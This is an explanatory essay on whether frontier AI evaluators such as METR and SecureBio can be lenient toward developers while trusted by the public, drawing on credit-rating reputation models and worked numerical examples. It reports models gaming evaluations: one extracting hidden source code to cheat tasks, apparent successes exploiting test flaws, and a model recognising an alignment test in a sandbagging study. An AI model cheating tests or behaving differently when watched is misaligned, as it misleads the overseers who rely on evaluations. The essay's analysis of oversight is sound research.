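# Reputation with paying clients versus reputation with the public for AI evaluators

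## What do AI evaluators do, and who judges their work?

An AI evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI model it did not build, or checks what the model's developer has claimed about its safety. These are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Evaluators look mainly for dangerous capabilities and behaviour: whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it could carry out AI research without people, and whether it deceives those who supervise it. Developers also run such tests themselves, but they invite outsiders partly for expertise they lack and partly because people have limited trust in a company's claims about the safety of its own product.

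The field is young and small. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that nonprofits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full-time on this work at the start of 2026. The work began informally. In 2023 the team that is now METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tried out early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later asked people not to call this an audit. The team had signed non-disclosure agreements, had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and never had the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI later released.

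### From access agreement to public summary

An evaluation now usually starts with a contract giving the evaluator access to things ordinary customers don't get, such as unreleased models, hidden reasoning, internal documents or staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says the contract should specify what the evaluator may see, how it must keep that information safe, what protects its independence, and what protects it from legal action. The contract also sets out what the evaluator may publish and who must approve it. Such terms rarely become public, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts. Under those terms, an evaluator may publish for research purposes if it first submits the text to OpenAI and gets written approval. The outputs of unreleased models are confidential, as are the terms of the contract.

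Testing comes next, and Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for it and often only days. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, which OpenAI released to a limited group of organisations in June 2026, the company gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version that does not refuse harmful requests, and the raw chain of thought, which is the text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR (2026) then gave the model software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

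The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. Excluding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to reach that conclusion.

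A second evaluator, SecureBio, examined the same model for biological risk. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of specialist knowledge, multi-step tasks such as designing proteins, and open-ended questioning by SecureBio's scientists. OpenAI switched off its content filters for the tests and suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

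Some evaluators run no tests. They read the developer's safety argument and judge whether the evidence supports it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes between confirming a developer's work, testing a model by independent methods, and lending the developer extra expertise. According to the Forum, developers choose when to bring in outsiders and how thorough their assessments are.

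The evaluator first reports privately to the developer, who can then fix problems before release. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which government testers found faults that developers then repaired. The developer also reviews whatever the evaluator wants to publish. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. Both sides informally understood that the staff would check for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone, and METR says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions or soften any wording. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

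The public sees a summary of an evaluator's work, usually in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. Sometimes the evaluator also publishes a longer account. Brundage and colleagues found the system card passages uneven. Some system cards mention outside testers only in general terms, and Google DeepMind often refers to third-party assessment without naming the assessor.

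### The kinds of evaluator

Donor-funded nonprofits take no money from developers, though METR, the best-known, accepts free use of their models. Paid research organisations do much the same work for fees or for credit towards the cost of running models. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors and says that some decline it. Government institutes test models at public expense. The UK AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff, is among the largest. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links such institutes. Commercial assurance firms sell audits and certificates against published standards, so far mostly for conventional computer security and much less for risks specific to AI.

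### Two audiences and what each can see

All of these organisations are certifiers, third parties that report on the quality of someone else's product. Financial auditors and credit-rating agencies are also certifiers. A certifier can have a different reputation with its paying clients than with the public.

A certifier's client reputation is what those who hire or admit it believe about its leniency, its discretion and how easy it is to deal with. Its public reputation is what those who rely on its reports believe about its accuracy and honesty. The public here includes governments, insurers, business customers and other researchers as well as ordinary citizens. A developer may also value accuracy, especially when it wants to find its own mistakes, but the two reputations can still differ because the two audiences rely on very different evidence.

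| | What the developer sees | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Every term, including publication rights | Usually nothing, sometimes a note on who approved the text |
| Requests for access | Each request, and how hard the evaluator pressed after a refusal | What the evaluator received, if it lists this |
| Findings | The draft | The published version |
| Negotiation over wording | The tone, and what the evaluator gave up | Nothing, unless the evaluator discloses it |
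| Work that led to no publication | That it took place | Usually nothing |

Secrecy is often justified, and it can extend even to an evaluator's own colleagues. METR (2026) says that under its rules on confidential information, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they use codenames even among themselves. Outsiders therefore cannot count the evaluations that were never made public.

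An evaluator can make part of its review process public if it has the right to. METR (2026) did so in May, after reviewing a section of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might automate research and development. METR published both its original review and an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned changes, with an appendix on the differences. Few published evaluations let readers follow the exchange this closely. Readers could see that METR had first found the evidence inadequate, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion of very low risk because of other evidence.

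### Why outsiders struggle to judge quality

When an evaluator publishes "we found no dangerous capability", readers can't tell from that sentence alone whether the model is harmless or the evaluator didn't look very hard.

A model's score depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps, and on how much computation the tester allows. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute in which allowing ten times as much computation improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the largest amount tested. A tester who stopped at the smaller amount would have published a lower, more reassuring score. Careless testing can also make a score too high. METR first measured a time horizon of roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4, then cut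 it to about 6 after people read through the apparent successes and removed those that exploited flaws in the tests.

OpenAI's playbook gives another example, about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The evaluator Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to block its release. The model still answered correctly. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning, and in 52 per cent of the samples it found clear signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. An evaluator who skipped that step could have reported only the reassuring result, and readers would not have known that anything was missing.

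A poor evaluator is found out when a dangerous model it cleared visibly fails, but serious failures are rare, so this takes a long time. In an invented example, one model in fifty carries a serious hidden danger. A careful evaluator catches nine such dangers in ten, a careless one catches three in ten, and neither raises false alarms. The careful evaluator then gives a clean report 98.2 per cent of the time and the careless one 99.4 per cent, a gap too small to notice in a handful of reports. The careless evaluator misses a danger about once in 71 evaluations. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. After fifteen reports, the careless evaluator in the example would have about an 81 per cent chance of having missed nothing, compared with 97 per cent for the careful one.

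Even a visible failure may not show that the evaluator did poor work, because developers often change a model after the evaluation. An evaluator that tested an early version can blame later changes, perhaps correctly.

Unlike the invented example, which gives the reader only a verdict, a report that sets out its methods can teach a specialist a good deal. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state the claim they tested, the harness, the budget and the checks they made for distorted results. These details help readers who have the skill and time to use them, though confidentiality limits what evaluators can disclose. Most people who rely on evaluations need a quicker way to decide which evaluators to trust, and none was available in October 2024. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) records that Lama Ahmad, who led OpenAI's work with outside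 testers, raised the concern at a workshop that month that no clear framework showed which evaluators were trustworthy, and on what subjects.

A developer can easily judge the qualities that make up an evaluator's reputation with clients. After one engagement, it knows whether the evaluator kept secrets, met the deadline and gave way in disputes over wording. An evaluator's reputation with clients can therefore form faster, and on better evidence, than its reputation with the public.

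### Access as a form of payment

An evaluator that takes no fees can still depend on developers for access. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it marks twelve of its fifteen evaluation reports as partnerships with a developer. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested after their release without the companies' involvement. Evaluators can test a released model independently, but they need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one or to examine incidents inside the company.

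Access therefore works much like a fee. The evaluator needs it to produce the reports that build its reputation, and the developer decides whether to grant it each time. Brundage and colleagues reason that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes the same point about evaluators who count on a developer for further work. Both arguments are about incentives, and neither shows that any particular evaluator softened a report.

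Access to a developer's models can be harder to replace than its fees, because a donor can make up lost income but only OpenAI can grant access to an unreleased OpenAI model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Losing access is less damaging than losing fees in another respect, because the evaluator can still pay its staff and can turn to other developers or to released models. Developers also want the credibility that a respected outsider lends them, and outside pressure can make them want it more. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), such pressure led Anthropic and OpenAI to promise in September 2026 that they would embed evaluators with "employee-like" privileges. The paper also concludes that independent evaluation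 still depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

An evaluator can gain or lose more than goodwill, and not only from developers. Developers control access, some pay fees, and they can hire an evaluator's staff. Donors and governments can also supply money. Officials and journalists give an evaluator influence when they act on its findings, and lawmakers can give it legal standing by requiring evaluations and deciding who may perform them. The question is which of these audiences can in practice reward or punish an evaluator, and whether that audience favours the evaluator that is right or the one that is easy to work with.

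## How can a certifier be known as lenient by clients and honest by the public?

A certifier can satisfy two audiences that want opposite things if each learns about it from different evidence. Economists have studied this mainly in credit-rating agencies. These agencies grade bonds by how likely the issuer is to default, and they get more than 90 per cent of their revenue from the issuers whose bonds they grade. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) quotes two former Moody's executives who described the agency very differently. Thomas McGuire said the agency was driven by a desire to preserve its track record. Mark Froeba said it had tried to replace a culture of getting the rating right with one that was "business-friendly".

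*Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel, 2015) models a rating agency that wants investors to think it credible and issuers to think it lenient. To maintain both reputations, the agency gives some bonds better ratings than they deserve. Frenkel calls this a double reputation and offers it as an explanation of why agencies inflated their ratings of mortgage securities in particular before the 2008 financial crisis.

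### Frenkel's model

The model has three kinds of player. An issuer wants to sell a bond and knows how good it is. Investors don't know, but will pay more for a highly rated bond if they trust the rating agency. The agency examines the bond and publishes a rating. Economists call such a rating "cheap talk" because the agency can publish a false one as easily as a true one, and only the fear of losing trust keeps it honest. Earlier models of cheap-talk reputation had one audience, and Frenkel added a second.

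In these models, an agency's reputation is what others believe about its type. Some agencies follow a fixed policy even when it loses them money, while opportunistic ones publish whichever rating will earn them the most in the long run. *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013), a survey that drew on a 2011 draft of Frenkel's paper, describes his fixed type as an agency that favours high ratings. *An experimental investigation of rating-market regulation* (Keser, Özgümüs and colleagues, 2017) adapts the published version and uses two types, one that always tells the truth and one that cooperates with the issuer by always reporting good quality. In either case, an issuer that knows its bond is bad learns something about the agency when the bond passes.

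A round of dealing in a model of this kind runs roughly as follows:

1. The issuer decides whether to hire the agency.
2. The agency examines the bond and publishes a rating.
3. Investors see the rating and decide what to pay for the bond.
4. The issuer compares the rating with what it already knew about the bond and revises its opinion of the agency.
5. The bond pays or defaults, investors revise their own opinion of the agency, and the issuer decides whether to come back with the next bond.

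Investors can't do what the issuer does in step 4. They see only the rating and, much later, whether the bond defaults, which is weak evidence because good bonds sometimes default and bad ones often pay. Bouvard and Levy, whose model has only a public reputation, emphasize that in Frenkel's model the same issuer keeps dealing with the agency and accumulates private information about it.

An agency's high ratings are valuable to issuers only if investors trust the agency. A reputation for leniency brings back issuers that have weak bonds, or expect to have some, and would avoid a strict agency. But the agency can profit from that reputation only as long as investors believe its ratings.

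If an opportunistic agency gives a bad bond an honest low rating, the issuer concludes that the agency is strict and may not return. A false high rating shows the issuer that the agency will help, and it does little harm to the agency's reputation with investors, who can't see that the rating is false. When the issuer's future business is worth more than the small loss of public trust, the agency inflates the rating so that the issuer will notice. A spoken promise of leniency would be less convincing, since any agency could make one to win the work, and a written promise might leak.

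Jeon and Lovo state that reputation keeps ratings truthful only if informed issuers do not already think the agency is too truthful. An agency that issuers consider incorruptible has the most to gain from showing one of them that it can be corrupted.

Investors in such an equilibrium know that some agencies inflate their ratings, but they can't tell which ones. They therefore discount every high rating a little, including those from honest agencies.

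### An invented example

These numbers are illustrative, not Frenkel's. Suppose everyone initially believes that a certifier has a 20% chance of being lenient and that 30% of products are bad. A lenient certifier passes every product, while a strict one passes all the good products and, by mistake, 10% of the bad ones.

A client submits a product that it knows to be bad, and the product passes. A lenient certifier was sure to pass it and a strict one had only a 10% chance of doing so. By Bayes' rule, the client's new estimate that the certifier is lenient is

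0.2 × 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.2 ÷ 0.28, or about 71%.

The public sees only that a product passed. A strict certifier passes 73% of all products (the 70% that are good, plus a tenth of the 30% that are bad), so a pass is hardly surprising from either type. The public's new estimate is

0.2 × 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.73) = 0.2 ÷ 0.784, or about 26%.

| What happened | Client's estimate that the certifier is lenient | Public's estimate |
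|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% |
| A good product passed | 20% | 26% |
| A bad product passed | 71% | 26% |
| A bad product failed, and the certifier published this | 0% | 0% |

These beliefs make the certifier far more attractive to a client with a bad product, and its approval is still worth almost as much as before. Before the first pass, the client would have estimated a 28% chance of getting a bad product through. It now estimates a 74% chance for its next bad product. The public's confidence that a product with a pass is good has fallen only from 89% to 88%.

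The public does catch up if it sees only passes, but slowly. It would need to see eight passes in a row to become as suspicious as the client became after one. Visible failures could speed this up. Suppose one bad product in ten fails in a way everybody notices, and good products never do. If a passed product failed this way, the public's estimate of the chance that the certifier is lenient would rise to 71% at once. But this would happen with only three products in a hundred, even if the certifier passed everything.

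The last row of the table suggests a trick for an opportunistic certifier, which could publicly fail somebody whose business it doesn't need. In the example a lenient certifier never fails anything, so a single published failure clears a certifier of all suspicion. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) modelled a similar practice, in which agencies rate bonds that nobody has asked them to rate. Publishing an unfavourable unsolicited rating raises an agency's standing with investors, because the agency then seems to resist the temptation to inflate ratings. The practice also lets the agency charge issuers more, since those that refuse to buy a rating can expect a bad one.

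### Why the number of clients matters

Frenkel's result holds for markets with few issuers, because only one client learns from an inflated rating that the certifier is lenient, and the certifier profits from this only when that client returns.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a certifier expects 20 more engagements, spread evenly over its clients. Giving one client a false pass costs it $15,000 in public reputation, but each time that client returns because it has learned the certifier is lenient, the certifier gains $10,000 it would otherwise have lost. With four clients, the favoured one returns five times, and the favour earns $50,000. With forty, the favoured one returns half a time on average, and the favour earns only $5,000, less than it costs. The certifier breaks even at about thirteen clients. Favouring all forty would not help, because each false pass carries its own cost.

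Clients could get round this by pooling what they know about a certifier. Forty issuers that did so would learn as fast as a single large issuer. But a secret shared by forty companies is likely to reach investors too, and the certifier would once again have the same reputation with clients and investors.

Mortgage securities came from a small number of large issuers, which fits Frenkel's model. Jeon and Lovo also cite, as support for the model, a finding by Harald Hau, Sam Langfield and David Marques-Ibanez that agencies gave more favourable ratings to large banks and to institutions likely to bring them further business. We would expect this under Frenkel's model, but we would also expect it if agencies simply pleased big customers and nobody inferred anything about anybody's type.

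*Believe Only What You See* (Elamin, 2012) offers a rival explanation for why ratings failed for mortgage-type securities but not for ordinary bonds. It attributes the difference to how far anyone can verify a rating, rather than to the number of issuers. The two markets differed in both respects, so the crisis alone can't settle which mattered more.

### An experiment with one client and one agency

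Keser and colleagues tested the client's side of the mechanism more directly. They paired 86 students in a laboratory for 20 rounds, with one student in each pair playing an issuer and the other a rating agency. The instructions used neutral words and didn't mention issuers or agencies. In each round, the issuer held a product that was equally likely to be good or bad, and decided whether to ask for a rating before anyone knew which it was. If the issuer asked, the agency saw the quality and chose what to report. Both players then learned the product's actual quality.

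The issuer received 160 points for a good rating, 20 for a bad one and 95 if it didn't ask for a rating. The agency received 10 points if the issuer didn't ask and 100 if it reported truthfully. For a false report, it received 90 points in one version of the game and 50 in the other. The lower score for a false report represented the damage a false rating does to the agency's standing with investors or regulators.

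Standard game theory predicts that the issuer never asks the agency for a report. The agency always loses points for a false report, so in the last round it would tell the truth. The issuer, expecting an average of 90 points from a truthful agency, would take the 95 points for not asking. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. Reputation changes this, because an issuer that sees even a one in fourteen chance that the agency will always report good quality does better by asking.

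The students mostly cooperated. Issuers asked for a rating 79 per cent of the time when the penalty was low and 71 per cent when it was high. Agencies called a bad product good in 57 per cent of cases under the low penalty and 46 per cent under the high one. Over the whole game, the difference between the low-penalty and high-penalty versions was not statistically significant. Issuers whose last bad product had received a good rating were more likely to ask again, as we would expect if they had learned the same lesson as the issuers in Frenkel's model.

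Agencies gave bad products far fewer false ratings in the final round, when they had no further business to win. This suggests that they had been inflating ratings for strategic reasons, since kindness towards a partner would not have stopped so abruptly. Agencies profited from the strategy, averaging 78 points a round under the low penalty and 63 under the high one, compared with the 10 they would have earned if nobody had asked for a rating. Issuers also gained. No investors took part, but in a real market they would have borne the cost.

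That absence limits what we can learn from the experiment about a double reputation. The penalty was fixed and certain, whereas Frenkel's agency is trying to keep an audience that can change its mind. Each agency also had only one client throughout, so the experiment shows that people will inflate ratings to keep a repeat client, but it can't show that they would stop if they had many clients.

### When the public is the only audience

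When rating agencies were accused of being lax, they replied that they would not put their reputation at risk. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests that defence in a model where the agency has only one reputation, among investors, for being committed to the truth. Clients learn nothing important in this model. The agency is tempted to be lenient because it earns a fee only when it gives a high rating, since projects with low ratings don't go ahead. Only the prospect of losing the public's trust holds it back.

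Mathis and colleagues found that the need for trust keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings every time. A better reputation lets the agency charge more for a high rating, so it also earns more immediately from a false one. As support, they note that the share of subprime mortgage securities with the top rating rose over the eight years before they wrote, though that trend is also consistent with Frenkel's account.

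The two models have different implications for up-front payment. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three big agencies under which issuers of these securities paid the fee before the agency began its analysis. In Mathis and colleagues' model, such a rule removes the agency's immediate reward for a false rating. In Frenkel's model, the agency would still have its reason to inflate, because it hopes for the next engagement and not for a bonus on this one. Keser and colleagues built up-front payment and automatic publication of every rating into their experimental game, and their agencies still inflated about half the time.

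Income from other sources also has different effects in the two models. In Mathis and colleagues' model, it helps keep the agency honest because the agency has more to lose if the public stops trusting it. Frenkel's mechanism depends on how much a particular client coming back is worth to the agency, so an agency with plenty of other income may still badly want a client back if that client offers something it can't get elsewhere.

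### Does the model fit AI evaluators?

Only a handful of developers build frontier models, far fewer than the thirteen or so clients at which favours stopped being worthwhile in the invented example. Evaluators who test these models before release work with the same developers repeatedly, and losing one means losing a large part of the market. Elamin's condition also holds, because outsiders can seldom verify a finding about a model they can't examine.

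In the basic model, an issuer learns that a rating agency is lenient only when the agency passes one of its bad bonds. An AI developer that sees a confidential draft of its evaluation can also find out when its model is safe, by objecting to a paragraph and seeing whether the evaluator removes it. The public sees only the final text and learns nothing from this exchange unless the evaluator publishes both versions, as METR did with its review of Anthropic's risk report.

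The assumption that fits AI evaluation worst is that clients know the quality of what they submit, because developers often don't know what their models can do or how they will behave. A developer that knows no more about its model than the public does learns no more from a pass. In the example, a pass would raise its estimate of the chance that the certifier is lenient from 20% to 26%, not to 71%. If its own tests had led it to put the chance of a serious flaw at 60%, a pass would raise the leniency estimate to 35%, or to 57% if they had led it to put that chance at 90%. The gap between what the developer and the public learn about an evaluator's leniency therefore grows with the quality of the developer's internal testing.

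A developer may also want a strict evaluator, at least in private. A bond issuer passes much of the risk to the buyer, but a developer keeps running its model after release and has to deal with whatever goes wrong. It can also repair a fault that an evaluator reports in time. An evaluator can therefore write a severe private report and a reassuring public one, and both may be accurate. Such a developer wants discretion about the results more than a lenient test, for instance about faults it decided not to repair. A double reputation in AI evaluation is therefore more likely to come from what evaluators leave out of their published reports than from how they test.

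Evaluators that take no fee, such as METR, ought to be well protected by the reasoning of Mathis and colleagues. But Frenkel's mechanism requires only that the certifier wants to be invited back, and these evaluators may still want that. However, the opportunistic agency in his model cares only about profit. People who founded a nonprofit because they were worried about dangerous AI may prefer a correct report to another invitation, which would make them more like the agencies in these models that stick to a policy regardless of profit.

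Outsiders can't observe an evaluator's motives, but a public refusal of fees is some evidence of them. If the refusal lowered everyone's initial estimate of the chance of leniency from 20% to 2%, a client whose bad product passed would raise its estimate only to 17%. A second such pass would raise it to 67%. A trusted evaluator that wanted clients to privately know it as lenient would therefore have to do more favours, and would have more public trust to lose if one came to light.

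Reports that no developer asked for are weaker evidence of an evaluator's honesty than they seem. METR's reports on Chinese models can't show how it treats the developers whose cooperation it needs, and the work of Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia shows that even a certifier that favours its clients can profit from being hard on others. Outsiders can learn more from several assessments of the same product. In *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, Baghai and Becker found that after a procedural mistake shut Standard & Poor's out of much of the market for rating commercial mortgage securities, the agency eased its standards relative to its competitors and won back some of the business. They could see this because most of the securities had ratings from more than one agency. Readers of the evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol could not compare METR and SecureBio in this way, since METR tested the model on software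 tasks and SecureBio tested it on biology.

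## When does a name for accuracy cost a certifier clients?

The agency in Frenkel's model profits because its clients know something about it that investors don't. But a certifier can lose clients by being accurate even when everyone has the same opinion of it. Bouvard and Levy model a certifier with a single public reputation for accuracy and two kinds of client. Sellers with good products prefer a strict certifier, because buyers pay more for products it has approved. Sellers with bad products also want the approval to be worth something, but they need a reasonable chance of getting it.

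In the model, each seller knows whether its product is good, but buyers don't. Bad products are so common that, without certificates, buyers would offer too little for owners of good products to sell. Sellers can apply for a certificate by paying a fixed fee in advance. Good products always pass, and a more accurate certifier catches more of the bad ones. Buyers see which products passed and assume that any product without a certificate is bad.

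### An example with a $20 fee

A hypothetical market has 100 good products, worth $100 each to buyers, and 100 bad ones, worth nothing. The owner of a good product won't sell it for less than $55, and the certifier charges $20. Without certificates, buyers would offer at most the average value of $50, so the good products would stay off the market.

Suppose a bad product has a 30% chance of passing. If all 200 sellers apply, 130 products pass, 100 of them good, and buyers pay about $77 for each. A good seller is left with $57 after the fee, which is just enough. A bad seller expects 30% of $77, or $23, which also covers the fee. So all the sellers apply, and the certifier collects $4,000.

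If the certifier improves until only 10% of bad products pass, a bad seller can expect at most $10 for its $20 fee, so only good sellers still pay and revenue halves. If the certifier gets worse and passes half the bad products, a certificate raises the price only to $67. Good sellers would be left with $47 after the fee, so they keep their products. Buyers realise that any product still on offer must be bad, and the market for certificates disappears. The same happens if every bad product passes, because buyers then learn nothing from the certificate.

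| Chance that a bad product passes | Good sellers applying | Bad sellers applying | Price of a certified product | Certifier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0 | $100 | $2,000 |
| 22% | 100 | 45 | $91 | $2,900 |
| 25% | 100 | 100 | $80 | $4,000 |
| 30% | 100 | 100 | $77 | $4,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | – | $0 |

Bad sellers start to leave when their chance of passing falls below one in four, and below one in five they have all gone.

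Bouvard and Levy let the owners of good products differ in the lowest price they would accept, which turns these steps into a smooth curve. Let q be the chance that a bad product passes and f the fee, as a fraction of a good product's value. Bad sellers keep applying until the price of a certified product falls to f/q, where they break even on average. A good seller is left with x = f/q − f after the fee, and applies if that is enough. The certifier's revenue is proportional to (1 − x) × F(x), where F(x) is the share of good sellers who would accept x. As the certifier becomes more accurate, x grows, so F(x) rises because more good sellers apply, while 1 − x falls because bad sellers drop out. If the lowest acceptable prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the fee is 0.2, revenue peaks when about 29% of bad products pass. It is 36% lower if either half or a fifth of them pass.

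A certifier's revenue doesn't always peak at an intermediate reputation for accuracy. Bouvard and Levy guarantee the peak by assumption in their 2013 working paper, and without that assumption revenue could keep rising or keep falling as the reputation improves. In the abstract of the version published in 2018, they write only that profit "can be" hump-shaped. In the model, the benefit to society has no such peak, because greater accuracy always brings more good products to market and only good products create value when sold. The certifier, however, collects the same fee from bad sellers as from good ones.

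### How a good reputation can make a certifier worse

A certifier beyond the peak would earn more if people thought it less accurate. In the example, it earns $2,000 a round when everyone believes that its tests pass 15% of bad products, and it would earn $4,000 if everyone believed that they pass 25%.

In Bouvard and Levy's model, the certifier can act on this over two rounds. Nobody, including the certifier, knows exactly how good its methods are. After the first round, everyone learns whether the product was good. Catching a bad product raises the certifier's reputation, passing one lowers it, and passing a good one changes nothing. The certifier can put effort into catching more bad products or into catching fewer, for instance by using poorer information in its analysis. It tries to catch more when its reputation is low, but once its reputation passes a certain threshold, it weakens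 its own test to attract sellers of bad products in the next round.

In Bouvard and Levy's model, unlike Mathis and colleagues', the certifier has already received its fee, so it lowers its standards only for the sake of its reputation. Up-front payment, the remedy New York's attorney general negotiated in 2008, therefore wouldn't help. The certifier also doesn't need to deceive anyone about its leniency, because buyers know roughly how lenient it is and pay accordingly.

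But the result depends heavily on the fee being fixed. In the example, a certifier that passes only 10% of bad products could raise its fee to $45. Good sellers would still be left with $55, and the certifier would collect $4,500, more than it could earn by being lenient at $20. That is the entire gain from trade in this market, so no certifier could earn more. Bouvard and Levy defend the fixed fee as realistic in the short run and in heavily regulated markets.

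An AI evaluator that charges no fee can't raise its price, but it could ask for more time or deeper access. A developer confident in its model might agree, because approval from a thorough evaluator is worth more. A developer that suspects a problem would have more reason to refuse.

In this model, as in Frenkel's, sellers know the quality of what they are selling. A seller who knew no more than the buyers would expect to receive $50 in the example whichever certifier it used, because a strict certifier approves fewer products but the approved ones sell for more. Accuracy therefore drives away only developers that have private reasons to doubt their products.

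### What a second certifier changes

The effect of competition depends on whether each seller uses one certifier or several.

If each seller can use only one certifier, the one with the better reputation for accuracy takes the whole market. Good sellers choose it because its approval is worth more. Bad sellers have to follow, because using a certifier that no good seller wants would reveal them as bad. A certifier that expects a rival to enter therefore has more to gain from accuracy than a monopolist would, and the range of reputations at which it would weaken its tests shrinks or disappears. But a certifier with a poor reputation may expect to lose the market anyway, so it has less reason to improve.

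If sellers can hold two certificates and the second is cheap enough, every seller who applies for one applies for both, because buyers would wonder why a seller with only one had avoided the other. The certifiers then have the same clients and no longer compete for them. A bad seller cares about its chance of passing both tests.

Suppose two certifiers in the example charge $10 each and make their mistakes independently. If each passes half the bad products, a bad product has a 25% chance of passing both, so all 200 sellers apply and each certifier earns $2,000. If one certifier improves and passes only 30%, the combined chance falls to 15%, the bad sellers leave, and both certifiers' revenue halves. The stricter a certifier's rival is, the more lenient the certifier has to be to maximize its revenue. A monopolist in this market does best by passing between a quarter and a third of bad products,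 but a certifier whose rival passes half of them does best by passing between a half and two-thirds.

Buyers are not necessarily worse off, because two lenient tests can together reveal as much as one strict test. Bouvard and Levy call the overall effect ambiguous when both certifiers are active throughout. In their published abstract, they claim only that several certificates may make the problem worse.

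Most bond issuers use several agencies. Bouvard and Levy cite a sample of 8,767 corporate bonds in which 99.5 per cent had ratings from both S&P and Moody's, and 70 per cent also had one from Fitch. Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, contrast two earlier studies of what new competition does. Becker and Milbourn found that corporate bond ratings became inflated and less precise as competition grew. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that insurers' ratings improved when a rival challenged a monopoly. The first result matches the model's prediction for sellers who hold several certificates, but Baghai and Becker point to other possible reasons for the difference, such as who uses the ratings.

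Their own study of how S&P won back lost business in commercial mortgage securities also measures how far the agency eased its standards. After more than a year without work on one type of these securities, S&P rated them 0.1 to 0.3 notches (steps on the rating scale) higher than its rivals did. The difference was larger for big issuers and big deals, and it did not appear in other types of commercial mortgage security. But S&P had lost the business because of a blunder, not because it was too strict. The case is therefore evidence that leniency can win clients back, but it is harder to show that accuracy drives them away.

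### Do developers use one evaluator or several?

In the more worrying of Bouvard and Levy's two cases, a client uses two certifiers that test the same quality. AI developers also often use several evaluators for one model, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these evaluators can test different qualities. METR's work on software tasks would not have caught a biological danger that SecureBio missed, so METR had no need to offset SecureBio's strictness by being lenient. A developer particularly worried about biology faces only the evaluator that tests biology.

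Within each subject, developers may be closer to using a single evaluator. Competition would make evaluators stricter only if outsiders could tell which evaluator was more accurate and rewarded developers for choosing it. Outsiders find accuracy hard to judge because a clean report is hard to interpret. If they treat any reputable evaluator as good enough, a developer with a safe model gains little by choosing the toughest one.

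In the model, a product without a certificate sells for nothing, but AI developers can also find customers for a system that no outsider has tested. Developers, including those whose systems are safe, are therefore easier to deter from hiring an evaluator than the sellers in the example.

### Sellers who fear a public rejection

Bouvard and Levy assume that everyone sees a rejection, which leaves out sellers who get a rating in secret and reveal it only if it is good. Issuers of commercial mortgage securities come close to doing this. According to Baghai and Becker, they show a planned deal privately to several agencies, hear what each would require for a given rating, and then choose which to hire. Chu (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information*, compares this to an auction in which agencies bid with their standards for the top rating and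 only the most favourable ratings reach the public.

In *Fear of Rejection?* (2013), Farhi, Lerner and Tirole explain why certifiers keep rejections secret. In their model, sellers don't initially know how good their products are, which fits AI developers better than Bouvard and Levy's assumption. Some certifiers approve only high-quality products, while others approve anything acceptable. A seller can try a demanding certifier first and, if rejected, go to an easier one. Authors do the same with academic journals, which rarely publish lists of the papers they reject.

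Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a high-quality product is worth $100, an acceptable one is worth $40, and the two are equally common. If a seller tries the demanding certifier first and the product fails, it sells later, and the delay reduces its value by 10%.

1. If every seller goes straight to an easier certifier, buyers pay the average value, $70.
2. One seller secretly tries a demanding certifier first. Half the time it gets $100. Otherwise it gets $70 less 10%, or $63. Its average is $81.50, so the other sellers copy it.
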